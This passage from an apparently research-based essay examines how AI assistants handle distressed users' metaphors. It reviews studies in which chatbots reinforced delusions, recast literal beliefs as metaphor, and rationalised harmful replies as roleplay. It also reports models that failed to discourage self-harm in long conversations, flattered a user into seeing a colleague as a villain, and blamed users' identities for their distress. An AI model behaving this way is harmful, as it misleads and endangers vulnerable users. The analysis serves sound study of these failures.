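Cognitive therapists have methods for helping a client change such an image. In a procedure that Richard Kopp and Michael Craw described in 1998, the therapist first asks what picture comes to mind, what else the client notices in it and what it feels like to be there. The therapist then asks the important question, which is how the client would change the image if they could do so in any way they liked. This introduces the idea that the image can change and lets the client decide how. Finally, the therapist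 asks what the image has in common with the client's situation and whether the change suggests anything the client could do.

Imagery rescripting, a related method, asks people to imagine a different course for a distressing memory, such as one in which an adult steps in to protect the child they were. In 2017, Morina and colleagues pooled trials of it and found large improvements. But those patients were working with a trained therapist, and a memory of a real event is very different from a metaphor like "I'm a house with the lights off". There is much less evidence for changing metaphors. *Working with Metaphor* presents a six-stage model for working with clients' metaphors and supports it with a single case.

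Rucińska and Fondelli (2022), in *Enacting Metaphors in Systemic Collaborative Therapy*, argue for connecting a client's metaphor to verbs, which they think can shift its meaning so that the client feels more able to act. With the dark house, an assistant might ask, "What do you do in there when the lights are off?" The user is then someone who does things inside the house, rather than the house itself. The user may not welcome this change, since a person who says they are a house may feel unable to do anything. Rucińska and Fondelli also want therapists to set aside their own interpretations and stay curious, which limits how far they can steer the client. They illustrate their approach with two cases but do not test it.

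Other therapists bring their own metaphors. In *Chemical Reactions, Drowning Swimmers, Owner's Manuals*, Nielsen (2026) describes dozens he has collected over 50 years, mostly for couples. He compares a nagging spouse to a hungry diner whom the waiter keeps ignoring, and a quarrelling couple to two harmless chemicals that become explosive when mixed. Some replace a metaphor that clients already have. Couples often half-consciously see him as a judge in a marital courtroom, so he tells them he isn't one and compares their sessions to music or tennis lessons, where the teacher has to watch them play.

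Nielsen cites McMullen and Tay's review as finding many studies in which clients reported more benefit when therapists used metaphors. This reading is generous, because the review found few empirical studies. He also cites a study by Casarett and colleagues (2010), in which patients rated cancer doctors higher when the doctors used more metaphors, but those doctors may also have been better communicators in other ways.

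The evidence that a new meaning can help people with depression is somewhat better, though the studies didn't test metaphors people had made themselves. In *Framing Depression As a Signal Promotes Positive Impacts on Offset Efficacy*, Schroder, Devendorf and Zikmund-Fisher (2022) randomly assigned 877 people to messages that presented depression either as a signal that serves a purpose or as a disease with known risk factors. The signal messages had better effects on stigma and on people's belief that a person can overcome depression. In another experiment, reported in PsyPost's *Psychologists developed a 20 minute tool to help people reframe their depression*, people read stories about the strength it takes to live with depression and then wrote about how their depression had shown their own strength. Afterwards they felt more capable of handling things in general.

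The second exercise is a better model for an assistant because the participants wrote the new meaning themselves, from their own lives. A ready-made message doesn't suit everyone. The Oslo patient found relief in calling depression a disease, and being told that it is really a signal could take that relief away, even if the same message helps the average reader.

### Replacing the user's meaning

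Many of the metaphors that therapists and doctors supply explain something they know more about than the client does. A cancer doctor knows how chemotherapy works. Nielsen has watched hundreds of quarrels and can reasonably say that most go round in circles. But when a user says they are a house with the lights off, they are describing their own state, which they know more about than the assistant does. An assistant can fairly safely compare worry to a smoke alarm that goes off when somebody makes toast, because it is explaining worry. It has much less basis for telling the user that their darkness is a smoke alarm.

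A metaphor that helps one person can easily go wrong with another, as Nielsen's own examples show. To make withdrawal seem more reasonable, he compares a partner who withdraws to villagers who retreat into a castle and pull up the drawbridge. This would suit the user with the dark house in some ways, since they are also keeping someone out, but it would cast their sister as an invading army when their only complaint was that she tidies. If the user liked the image and kept it, the assistant would have made a small family problem worse while appearing supportive.

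The user might well keep a meaning the assistant offers, since readers in Hendricks's study took up "battle" after reading one paragraph about a stranger. Someone who is grateful to the assistant, or thinks it knows about psychology, has even more reason to go along. An assistant can therefore replace a user's meaning without either of them noticing.

Hendricks draws a similar conclusion from her own experiments. She began the research because "battle" seemed wrong for someone close to her, who spent much of the illness in bed, but she doesn't recommend replacing it with "journey". Some people feel energised by the battle metaphor, and she argues that the person who is ill should choose the metaphor, not doctors, researchers or even close family.

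An assistant can challenge the conclusion a user draws from "I'm a broken machine" without taking over the image. It can say plainly that it doesn't think the user is worthless, or it can ask Kopp and Craw's question and let the user decide what happens to the machine. Either response allows for the fair objection that people aren't always the best judges of their own metaphors, and that a good friend would sometimes challenge a statement like this.

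### When an addition is defensible

Nobody has tested when an assistant's additions to a user's metaphor help and when they harm, and Mathieson and colleagues' role-plays can't answer that question. But the evidence suggests four conditions, and an addition should meet all of them.

An assistant that adds to a user's metaphor should do so tentatively, by offering one small detail and leaving the meaning open. Starting with "maybe" is not enough, because "Maybe you're afraid of the light" is still a diagnosis.

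The user should also find it easy to reject a detail the assistant adds. The assistant can acknowledge that it may be wrong, for example by asking "or is that not it?" It also helps if the detail isn't flattering or hopeful. A doormat is easier to reject than a lamp, because rejecting a lamp can feel like rejecting help.

The assistant should tie any addition to something the user said, closely enough that the user can see where it came from. This rules out most additions in reply to a first message, because a single line gives the assistant so little to go on. Once the user has mentioned the knocking and the sister, the assistant has more to build on.

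If the user corrects the addition, the assistant should drop it rather than defend it, offer a slightly different version or bring it up again later. The assistant should also drop it if the user replies without mentioning it, because they have probably declined it politely.

The last thing the user said about their sister was, "She comes round and tidies. I'd let her in if she'd just sit down." A bad addition would be, "It sounds like your sister is trying to bring some light into your house, and part of you is scared to let it in. What if you left one lamp on for her?" This describes the tidying, which the user objects to, as bringing light, and treats the user's decision as fear. It also suggests leaving a lamp on, when the user turned off the lights so that nobody would knock. The "what if" sounds gentle, but the user can't say no without first arguing that they aren't scared.

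A better version would be, "You'd let her in if she'd just sit down. Could there be a note on the door for her to read before she knocks, or is that not it?" The assistant invented the note, which has its own implications, such as that the user wants to explain themselves and that the sister would pay attention. But the note follows from the knocking, and the user can decide what it says or reject it in one word.

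If the user writes back, "No, she'd correct the spelling", the assistant should say "No note, then" and return to the sister sitting down. If they write, "It'd say leave the hoover in the car", they have given the note words that the assistant could not have made up and that they could text to her.

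## When to stop using the metaphor

By the end of that exchange, the user had made the note on the door their own by deciding what it said. But even a metaphor the user likes can stop being useful. An assistant that keeps using it may end up discussing a house when the user wants to talk about their sister, or treating something the user believes is real as a metaphor.

### Signs that the image has stopped helping

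The clearest sign that the assistant should stop using a metaphor is that the user corrects the metaphor. When a user writes "it's not really a house thing, I'm just knackered", the assistant should use the literal description instead. Another question about the house would imply that the correction didn't matter.

If a user ignores the metaphor, that is weaker evidence that they want to stop using it. When the assistant asks about the house in the metaphor and the user describes an argument at work, they may have dropped the metaphor or they may be explaining it. The assistant can discuss the argument without mentioning the house. This loses little, because the user can always bring the house back.

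The assistant should also use plain words when a user asks for practical help. Suppose a user who has described themselves as having faulty wiring asks, "How do I get my doctor to take me seriously?" If the assistant suggests telling the doctor that the wiring needs checking, the user has to translate the advice before using it.

Growing hopelessness is harder to judge. Over several messages, the user might add that the heating has failed, the pipes have frozen and the street is empty. They may be accurately describing something they have never told anyone, which can be a relief. Or they may be adding details only because they fit the image, as frozen pipes fit an unheated house. The assistant can check by asking about something outside the image, such as what today was like. If that answer is just as bleak, the hopelessness extends well beyond the metaphor, and the assistant should ask about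 suicide again.

### When the user may mean it literally

"There is a wire in my chest" could be a metaphor for tension or a description of a sensation. *Beyond Pain Scales* quotes the philosopher Christian Grüny, who writes that his abdominal pain feels like being stabbed partly because he really does feel assaulted by something alien, though he doesn't believe there is a knife. The wire could also be real, since surgeons often close the breastbone with steel wire after heart surgery. Or the sentence could express a delusion, a fixed belief held despite strong evidence against it.

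Clinical research offers limited help in deciding when to stop using a metaphor. According to Rossetti, Brambilla and Papagno (2018), in *Metaphor Comprehension in Schizophrenic Patients*, people with schizophrenia often miss the figurative meaning of an expression and accept the literal one, a tendency known as concretism. Brain-imaging studies that Altavilla and colleagues cite suggest that these patients still know what the words mean but have trouble suppressing the literal reading and using the context. *Metaphor in psychosis* reports that people who merely score high on a questionnaire about schizophrenia-like traits can tell apt metaphors from inapt ones as well as other people can. *The Comprehension of Familiar and Novel Metaphoric Meanings in Schizophrenia* describes conflicting evidence on how far the underlying difficulty with meaning extends.

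Nearly all of this work tests how patients understand other people's metaphors. Altavilla and colleagues point out that far fewer studies examine the metaphors patients produce themselves. The findings therefore can't show whether a particular user means the wire literally. A person with schizophrenia can say their heart is broken and mean it figuratively, as anyone else would.

The research gives an assistant a reason to be careful about adding its own imagery. If the assistant asked "Who's pulling on that wire?", a user who tends to take language literally might conclude that someone is actually pulling a wire.

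Some people cannot clearly tell whether they mean something as a metaphor or believe it. *Schizophrenic Consciousness in the Light of the Phenomenological Epoché* quotes a patient who said, "I can't distinguish between thought, imagination, and reality." An assistant that asks whether a user means a statement metaphorically or literally should be ready for the answer "I don't know".

### Asking about the wire

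Nobody seems to have tested a wording for this question, so what follows is inference. "Would you tell me more about the wire?" will often be enough. A user who answers "It pulls tight whenever my boss emails" is probably describing tension. One who answers "They put it in while I was asleep" probably believes it. If the answer leaves room for doubt, the assistant can ask directly:

> "When you say there's a wire in your chest, is that what it feels like, or do you think there's really a wire there?"

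This supplies two answers, so it isn't a clean question. But it doesn't favour either, whereas "You don't actually think there's a wire, do you?" pushes the user towards no. If the user is describing a physical feeling, the assistant should find out whether it is new or painful, because the user may need a doctor urgently.

Only the user can say whether they mean the wire literally, but believing in it doesn't make it real. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) summarises the clinical advice for responding to such beliefs. Clinicians acknowledge the person's distress without agreeing with the belief. They ask what the person believes and how it affects them, and question the belief only cautiously, because a blunt challenge can make the person defensive and damage the therapeutic alliance.

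An assistant could tell a user who believes someone put a wire in them, "That sounds frightening. I don't know of any reason to think someone put a wire in you, but I can see that something feels badly wrong. What has it been like today?" It should also find out whether the user plans to do anything about the wire, since they might try to cut it out, and encourage them to see a doctor, preferably with a person they trust. From then on, it shouldn't use the wire as a metaphor.

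The opposite mistake is to treat a literal belief as a metaphor. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026), research assistants graded ChatGPT's conversations with a simulated user. One noted that ChatGPT-5 consistently recast the user's manic or delusional ideas as metaphors, while also suggesting grounding exercises and outside help. This may calm some people, but "The wire is your anxiety" still reinterprets what the user said, and a user who believes in the wire could take it as agreement that the wire exists.

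### False beliefs in long conversations

A single reply that uses a user's metaphor may seem harmless even if the conversation is going badly. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) makes this point about psychosis, where a user can deteriorate over a conversation in which each reply looks benign. Several groups therefore studied whole conversations in 2026, but they measured delusional content rather than metaphor. In the studies of real chat logs, the classifiers had instructions not to count figurative statements as delusional. This work provides no direct evidence about how an assistant should respond to a distressed user's metaphor.

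*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on conversations collected from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them through a support group. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The researchers drew up 28 codes for user and chatbot behavior and had a language model apply them to 391,562 messages. It labelled 15.5% of the users' messages as delusional.

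The chatbot often rephrased what the user had said, extended it, and then told the user how important it was. The classifier marked 36.3% of chatbot messages as summarizing the user's words, but this figure is probably too high, because people who checked a sample agreed with the label on only three of the nine messages it had marked.

Two of the cases involve figurative or fictional language. One user asked the chatbot to disregard reality, and they conversed in what Moore and colleagues call "obscure metaphors". Another began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters. These cases show that a conversation can move from fiction to belief, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because everyone in the sample had already come to harm.

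### The chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used almost the same chat logs to study what made a delusional message more likely. Its statistical model treats each delusional message as making later ones more likely, whether from the sender or the other party. This effect fades with each turn, and the effects of messages that come close together add up.

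Each kind of influence adds β × z to the log-odds that the next message will be delusional. The quantity z rises with every delusional message and then decays exponentially, and β is its weight.

| Influence | Strength (β) | Turns until a push halves | Average effect on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
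| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, with only about 5% of the effect remaining after two of the chatbot's turns. The chatbot's effect on its own later messages was the largest on average. An increase of 1.09 in the log-odds roughly triples the odds, which would raise the chance of a delusional reply from the model's baseline of about 7% for a typical participant's chatbot to 19%.

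The two kinds of self-influence have similar strengths and half-lives. Much of the gap between their averages seems to come from the chatbots producing delusional messages more often than the users did (28.6% of messages compared with 15.3%).

Mehta and colleagues also found that their model fitted the data much better when it included the chatbot's influence on the user. This is evidence against the idea that chatbots only echoed beliefs their users would have developed anyway, but it doesn't prove causation. If a conversation stays on one subject, its delusional replies will cluster together, even if none of them causes the next. The model also left out refusals and corrections, so it can't show what happens when a chatbot admits it was wrong.

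*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 589 stretches of conversation from 18 of these users. A newer model wrote the next reply at successive user messages in each stretch. The original chatbot's earlier replies stayed in the transcript, where the newer model would read them as its own. Another model, GPT-5.1, judged the new replies.

The original replies showed delusional behaviour 86.2% of the time, partly because the researchers had chosen passages for their harmful content. The rate was 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 50.3% for GPT-4o when the researchers ran it again, and 15.6% for GPT-5.4. Newer and larger models didn't always do better.

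Longer conversation histories made several chatbot behaviours worse. After a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate at which chatbots failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 extra messages of earlier conversation. Adding 100 messages raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about four percentage points, even after Moore and colleagues allowed for how often the chatbot's earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. The length of a conversation therefore seems to matter, as well as what the chatbot has already said.

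Before replying, Qwen3.5, a Chinese open model, produced reasoning that often justified harmful replies by treating the conversation as creative writing, roleplay or "metaphorical narrative". In one conversation about AI sentience, its reasoning was that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense but was "alive" within the story. Treating a user's words as metaphor can become an excuse for not finding out what the user believes.

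These three studies share most of their participants, so they aren't independent confirmations of one another.

### Redirecting a user in their own vocabulary

An assistant can also reinforce a belief while trying to move the user away from it. Kirgis and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5. One research assistant wrote that ChatGPT-5 "both redirected the user and reinforced its delusion in one sentence" because it used vocabulary similar to the user's. Telling the person with the wire to "try to sleep, so the wire can loosen" might do the same, because the advice is sensible but treats the wire as real.

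This is one person's note about one simulated conversation. Another research assistant at first took ChatGPT-5's elaborate language as a sign that it was reinforcing a delusion, but found on rereading that it was only repeating the same content. Shared vocabulary can therefore also mislead people who grade replies.

Simulations by Aquilina and colleagues help distinguish accepting a user's premises from being kind. The researchers ran 4,200 conversations between six models and simulated users whose distress worsened, some with delusional beliefs and some without. At the stage where users mentioned harm, the small open model OLMo 3 7B directed them to help in 37.2% of its replies to users without delusions, but only 8.3% of its replies to users with them. When asked to assess the distress, the models recognised it about equally well in both groups.

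In the delusional conversations, models that had accepted the user's premises for many turns in a row were less likely to direct them to help (a correlation of −0.44). Models that had validated the user's emotions for many turns were also less likely to do so, but to the same extent whether or not the user was delusional. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 largely avoided this weakness, confirming delusions in fewer than 5% of their replies to delusional users.

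### What this suggests about the assistant's own images

An assistant might keep building on a metaphor the way these chatbots kept up a delusion, though this is an inference. It could happen because a language model writes each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. A lamp it invented in its second message is still in the conversation when it writes its tenth, and by then it may treat the lamp as part of the house, though the user never mentioned one.

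*The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a case closer to ordinary conversation. A user asked ChatGPT, in neutral terms, about dismissing someone at work. ChatGPT portrayed the colleague as a villain and tried to persuade the user of this with a motivational speech. The user noticed and objected, but an exhausted user might not.

Some evidence suggests that staying with a user's metaphor may do no harm. When the simulated users in Aquilina and colleagues' study had no delusions, models that accepted their premises for longer were slightly more likely to direct them to help (a correlation of +0.26). Most people who speak in metaphor resemble those users more than the delusional ones. The stronger concern is with details the assistant itself added to the metaphor.

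An assistant can easily act on that concern by keeping track of who supplied each detail. It can keep using the knocking and the tidying, which came from the user. It should drop the lamp, which it added itself, unless the user has used or developed that detail, and a polite "yeah, maybe" doesn't count. If most of the details came from the assistant, it should return to plain words.

### The risk of dropping the image abruptly

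Dropping a metaphor can also hurt the user. Someone who has spent several messages describing themselves as a house, and then gets a paragraph about professional support, may conclude that they shouldn't have mentioned the house. A research assistant working with Kirgis and colleagues described ChatGPT-5 making "an abrupt 180" and imploring the user to seek help. The simulated user was showing signs of mania or psychosis, so the urgency may have been right, but a sudden change in tone can still feel like a refusal to listen.

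When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that it had forgotten their rapport with GPT-4o and couldn't follow the private language they had built with the older model. They were reacting to many changes at once, so their complaints don't show how much the lost language mattered. Some private languages also weren't worth keeping, since some users in the chat logs had developed rituals and coded messages to preserve a chatbot they thought was conscious.

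An assistant can be both safe and warm. In Aquilina and colleagues' simulations, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 were about equally safe, but on a scale from 0 to 2 for dismissing the user's emotions, Claude scored 0.71 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.38. Human raters agreed only modestly about dismissiveness, so the size of this gap is uncertain.

### Leaving the image and keeping the meaning

Suppose the user with the dark house returns a few days later and writes, "She came on Sunday. I lay on the floor till she went. It's all wall now, no door. What do I even say to her?" The wall is bleaker than anything they have said before, so the assistant asks about suicide again, and the user says no. They have also asked a practical question about a real person, which is a good reason to stop using the metaphor.

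Replying "Maybe we could look for a window in that wall" would add a detail to the metaphor without answering the user's question. Replying "I'm sorry you're struggling. Have you thought about speaking to a therapist?" stops using the metaphor but also ignores what the user said about their sister.

A better reply would be, "You said you'd let her in if she'd just sit down. You could text her something like, 'Sorry about Sunday. Would you come round and just sit with me? Please don't tidy.' You can change anything that doesn't sound like you."

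This reply doesn't mention the lights or the wall, but it keeps the point the user was making with the house, that they want their sister's company without the tidying. The assistant has guessed that the user is sorry about Sunday, and the last sentence makes that guess easy to correct.

The user might answer, "I'd cut the sorry. I'll leave the hall light on for her." The assistant can now mention the light, because this time the user brought it up.

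## How current assistants respond

The replies recommended so far keep to details the user supplied and let the user say what the metaphor means. It isn't known whether ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini usually reply this way. No study seems to have tested assistants on users' metaphors and counted how often they repeat, explore, extend, reinterpret or drop the image. The available evidence is indirect and concerns how models respond to distress, ambiguous events and personal details in general.

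Some researchers even keep metaphor out of their material. *StoryMI* (2026), a system that generates therapy dialogues, tells its simulated clients to use colloquial language and "avoid metaphors and dramatic wording". This probably makes the clients sound less theatrical, but it should also keep them from describing themselves in metaphor, for example as a house with the lights off.

### How often models ask, reflect and interpret

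*Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison with human clinicians. The team worked with clinical psychologists to define ten "moves" a therapist can make in a turn. Each move is defined by what the turn does, not by its grammar, so a question that puts forward the therapist's own theory counts as an interpretation.

They applied the scheme to human therapists and to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT 5.6 Terra, in two settings. In the first, each model read a real therapy transcript up to a certain point and wrote the therapist's next turn. Most of these sessions were cognitive or behavioural therapy. In the second, each model ran whole text sessions with 40 invented clients, all played by another model. The table gives the percentage of turns that contained each move, averaged over the three models.

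| Move | What the therapist does | Human clinicians | Models continuing real sessions | Models in simulated sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks for information or greater depth | 27.4 | 64.4 | 46.0 |
| Shared understanding | Reflects, validates or paraphrases without adding an explanation | 56.6 | 18.2 | 44.8 |
| Interpretation | Offers a theory of what something means or why it happens | 3.4 | 1.6 | 14.3 |
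| Skill building | Teaches or rehearses a skill | 8.3 | 7.6 | 0.3 |
| Psychoeducation | Explains how something works in general | 5.4 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Action planning | Works out a concrete next step | 4.3 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| Challenge | Tests a belief or points out a discrepancy | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Goal setting | Chooses what to work on | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Process alignment | Checks or repairs how the session is going | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
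| Support for change | Strengthens hope or motivation | 1.8 | 0.5 | 3.2 |

Clinicians reflected what clients said about twice as often as they asked questions, while models continuing the same sessions asked questions more than three times as often as they reflected. In one session, a client said their marriage had recently ended and they felt very down and anxious. The therapist suggested starting with the depression. Of 16 replies the models wrote at that point, 14 only asked for more information, such as "How long ago did the divorce happen?"

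The scheme doesn't separate clean questions from leading ones, so a high rate of questions doesn't show that assistants respond well to metaphor. "What kind of off is that?" and "Is it lonely in there?" would probably both count as inquiry. The labelling rules also count restatements phrased as questions, which means "So you're worn out?" could qualify if the user had already mentioned being tired.

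The figures for interpretation matter more here, and they varied widely with the setting. Models offered interpretations in 1.6% of turns when they continued a human therapist's session and 14.3% when they ran the session themselves. Baldo and colleagues think models take their cue from the human turns they have just read. A user who opens a chat with an assistant gives it no such cue, so the higher figure is more relevant. It is also less certain, because the clients and their problems were invented. Interpretation is also hard to identify. When five licensed psychologists labelled the human sessions and two sets of simulated ones, their agreement was 0.45 for interpretation and 0.71 for inquiry, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

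The models' instructions may also have shaped these results. The prompt limited each turn to two sentences and told the model to ask a question, reflect or propose a focus, but never to combine them. It stated that a single question was a valid turn. It also told the model to "connect to patterns", which comes close to asking it to interpret.

Another instruction barred the models from quoting the client or echoing the client's phrases, though they could paraphrase. This probably prevented the parroting that makes some chatbots irritating. But repeating a metaphor is also the reply that changes it least, and the audit can't show whether a model would have repeated "a house with the lights off" without this instruction.

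### Too much advice or too many questions

An earlier paper, *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* (Scholich, Barr and colleagues, 2025), found nearly the opposite problem. In the study, 17 licensed therapists typed replies to two scripted users. One was torn between a girlfriend and their family, and the other described depression and social anxiety, then expressed suicidal thoughts. Seven chatbots, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and the companion app Replika, received the same messages in May 2024.

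Therapists asked for more detail 6.6 times on average, and chatbots 3.4 times. Chatbots made more suggestions (7.4 against 3.0) and also reassured, affirmed and taught more. But they wrote about 1,415 words each, compared with 393 for the therapists. Per thousand words, the chatbots made fewer suggestions than the therapists (about 5 against 8), so their higher total went along with writing more. They still asked for more detail far less often (about 2 times per thousand words against 17).

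Several of the therapists' complaints were about chatbots drawing conclusions too early. After two messages, some chatbots said the second user seemed to have symptoms of social anxiety. About half the therapists liked the phrasing. The others thought it sounded like a diagnosis, and one imagined the user thinking, "how do you know I have social anxiety?"

The difference between the two studies could come from the models, the instructions or the task. *Therapeutic Functions in Large Language Model Responses to Emotional Disclosures*, by Notsu, Ryan and colleagues (2026), makes it unlikely that the studies differ only because the 2026 models are much newer than the 2024 ones and reply with more questions. In June 2026 they sent 54 messages about everyday emotional difficulties to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no instructions. Two coders with clinical training classified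 the contents of the 162 replies and found that 85% included a suggestion for handling the emotion, while 35% included a question or an invitation to reflect.

Older models show the same tendency more strongly. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) examined three models' replies to 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Nearly all the replies gave advice, and no model asked a question in more than 11% of its replies.

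| Models | Instructions | Task | Questions | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven chatbots, May 2024 | None beyond the product's own | Reply to 5 or 6 scripted messages in each of two scenarios | Half as many as therapists | More than twice as much as therapists |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 | A 150-word limit | One reply to a Reddit post | 1–11% of replies | 89–99% of replies |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | One reply to a simulated message | 35% of replies | 85% of replies (about emotions) |
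| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2, GPT 5.6 Terra | Act as a therapist, in two sentences, doing one thing | Continue a real session or run a simulated one | 64% or 46% of turns | 5% or 7% of turns (action planning) |

The studies in the table define questions and advice differently, and a long reply has room for both, while a two-sentence turn may not. Still, the last two rows involve models of roughly the same generation, two of the three developers are the same, and the balance between questions and advice is reversed. The task clearly matters, because the models in the last row asked fewer questions in simulated sessions than in real ones under the same prompt. The prompt probably matters as well, since it demanded brevity and made the model a therapist with a whole session ahead of it. (Offering the models the ten moves as tools to choose from also reduced their questions in real sessions,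 to 44% of turns.)

Responses also vary by model. In the test without instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 invited the user to explore in about two thirds of its replies, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in fewer than one in ten. No study has given the same models both sets of instructions and both tasks, so it is unclear how much the model, the instructions and the task each contribute. The best guess is that current models can ask plenty of questions when their instructions favour it, but many reassure and advise by default.

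The situation Notsu and colleagues tested most closely resembles a person typing one line about a dark house into an ordinary chat. But language models wrote the test messages, and the replies came through a developer interface, without the extra instructions and safety filters that a consumer product may add.

### Supplying a meaning the user left open

In the same test, 67% of replies explained part of the user's emotional experience, such as why the emotion had arisen, and 32% named an emotion the user had not mentioned. Gemini 2.5 Pro often named such emotions, while the other two models did so in about 20% of replies. Notsu and colleagues conclude that the models supplied emotional meaning more often than they elicited it from the user.

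The 67% shouldn't be compared directly with the 14% from the simulated therapy sessions. It is a share of whole replies, which could be much longer than two sentences, and general psychological information counted as interpretation. Supplying a meaning can also help, since some people lack a word for what they feel, and naming an emotion can make it less intense. But a user who calls themselves a dark house has already found words for the feeling, and a named emotion in the reply may replace those words.

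Models' replies usually follow a pattern that makes such a replacement likely. Gueorguieva and her co-authors divided replies into tactics, such as validating feelings or giving information, and looked for recurring sequences. Most of the models' replies began by paraphrasing and validating, sometimes after an expression of sympathy, then moved on to advice, information and more paraphrasing. The full template matched 83–90% of the models' replies. Human replies varied more, but readers rated them less empathic.

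An assistant following this pattern might answer "I'm a house with the lights off" with "It sounds like you're feeling drained and disconnected right now. That's completely understandable. Sometimes small steps, like a short walk, can help bring a little light back in." The example is invented, but each part is typical of the template. The assistant first assumes that the darkness means exhaustion and disconnection, and it ends by adding a hopeful detail to the image. Many users would find the reply kind, and the ratings suggest they might prefer it to a human's.

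Research on ambiguous social situations suggests that models tend to choose one interpretation even when the evidence supports several. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) tested GPT, Gemini and Claude models on accounts of other people's behaviour that could be read in several ways. Only 9 of 72 replies (12.5%) preserved the ambiguity. The models often sided with the user's reading when the account was in the first person, but more often offered a detached reinterpretation or reversed the original reading when it was in the third person. A model can therefore err by deciding against the user's reading as well as by agreeing with it too readily.

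Asking again can make the answer firmer. Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Too Much Into It?*, gave eight open models 604 short stories in which someone behaved ambiguously towards the narrator. Three follow-up messages then returned to the same event without adding any evidence. To track the replies, they scored each explanation by how well it reflected on the narrator and how certain it sounded, using

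CWIV = (1/N) × Σ vᵢcᵢ

where N is the number of explanations that concerned the narrator, v is −1, 0 or 1 for an unfavourable, neutral or favourable one, and c is 1/3, 2/3 or 1 for a possible, likely or highly certain one. The average rose from 3.8% in the first reply to 17.7% in the fourth. When the narrator had also disclosed symptoms of depression, it rose from 4.9% to 20.0%.

The score can rise when explanations become either kinder or firmer, and the last message explicitly asked for a clearer answer. But the models' replies to that message were more certain when it followed the earlier exchange than when they received it alone, so the conversation itself added some certainty. A user who asks an assistant several times what their metaphor means might get a more confident answer each time without having told it anything new.

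Mentioning depression also made the first reply more negative. The share of explanations that cast the same event in a negative light rose from 30% to 39%. A dark metaphor might also lead a model to interpret the rest of a message more negatively, but Fong and colleagues tested only plain statements of symptoms. They also didn't measure how the explanations affected readers.

### Explaining distress by the user's identity

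The closest parallel to imposing a meaning on a metaphor comes from an audit of how models use personal details. In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added a single sentence, such as "I'm an immigrant", to the start of social media posts about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or loneliness. They left the rest of each post unchanged, so any consistent difference between the replies had to come from that sentence.

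Each post appeared in 16 versions. Nine named a marginalised identity (gay, lesbian, bisexual, trans, Black, Latino, Muslim, disabled or immigrant) and four named a majority one (straight, cisgender, White or Christian). Two more described the writer as a student or a teacher, to control for the effect of disclosing anything at all, and one added nothing. Six models replied to every version. GPT-5 nano judged whether each reply presented the identity as a cause of the distress when the post had not. One of the researchers checked 50 of these judgements and disagreed with one.

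In one post, the writer worried about rent, a relationship and recovery from surgery. The model's reply mentioned "financial worries" when the post opened with "I'm White", but replaced that phrase with "your immigration status" when the post opened with "I'm an immigrant". In another pair of replies, a writer's shame about their emotions became shame about their bisexuality.

Such replies were rare on average but common in particular cases. The figures below are the percentages of replies that blamed the identity. The first two columns of figures cover posts by people with suicidal thoughts, and the last two cover a second collection of posts about self-harm.

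| Model | Suicidal thoughts: marginalised identity | Suicidal thoughts: majority identity | Self-harm: marginalised identity | Self-harm: majority identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.6 | 0.5 | 8.7 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 4.8 | 0.5 | 8.9 | 0.2 |
| All six models | 1.9 | 0.2 | 3.6 | Not reported separately |

GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and MedGemma, a medical model, showed smaller differences of 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points. Phi-4-mini almost never attributed the distress to the user's identity. The effect was largest for immigrants. Gemini linked their distress to being an immigrant in 14% of replies in the first collection and 34% in the second. The rate never exceeded 1.4% for students and teachers, so the models aren't just linking distress to whatever a user mentions.

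The six models together blamed a marginalised identity in 5.8% of replies to posts about loneliness that didn't mention suicide, about three times the rate for posts about suicidal thoughts. Ordinary safety measures would not have caught this, because the identity hardly affected whether a model recognised the suicide risk or gave crisis resources.

Assistants assume unstated facts about users in much the same way that they impose meanings on metaphors. The user mentions something, and the model connects it to a familiar story about people like them and presents the connection as understanding. Because the tone is sympathetic, the user has to contradict a kind reply to correct the mistake. Telling a user who describes themselves as a house "You've been shutting people out" makes the same kind of assumption as mentioning "your immigration status" to a user who only brought up rent.

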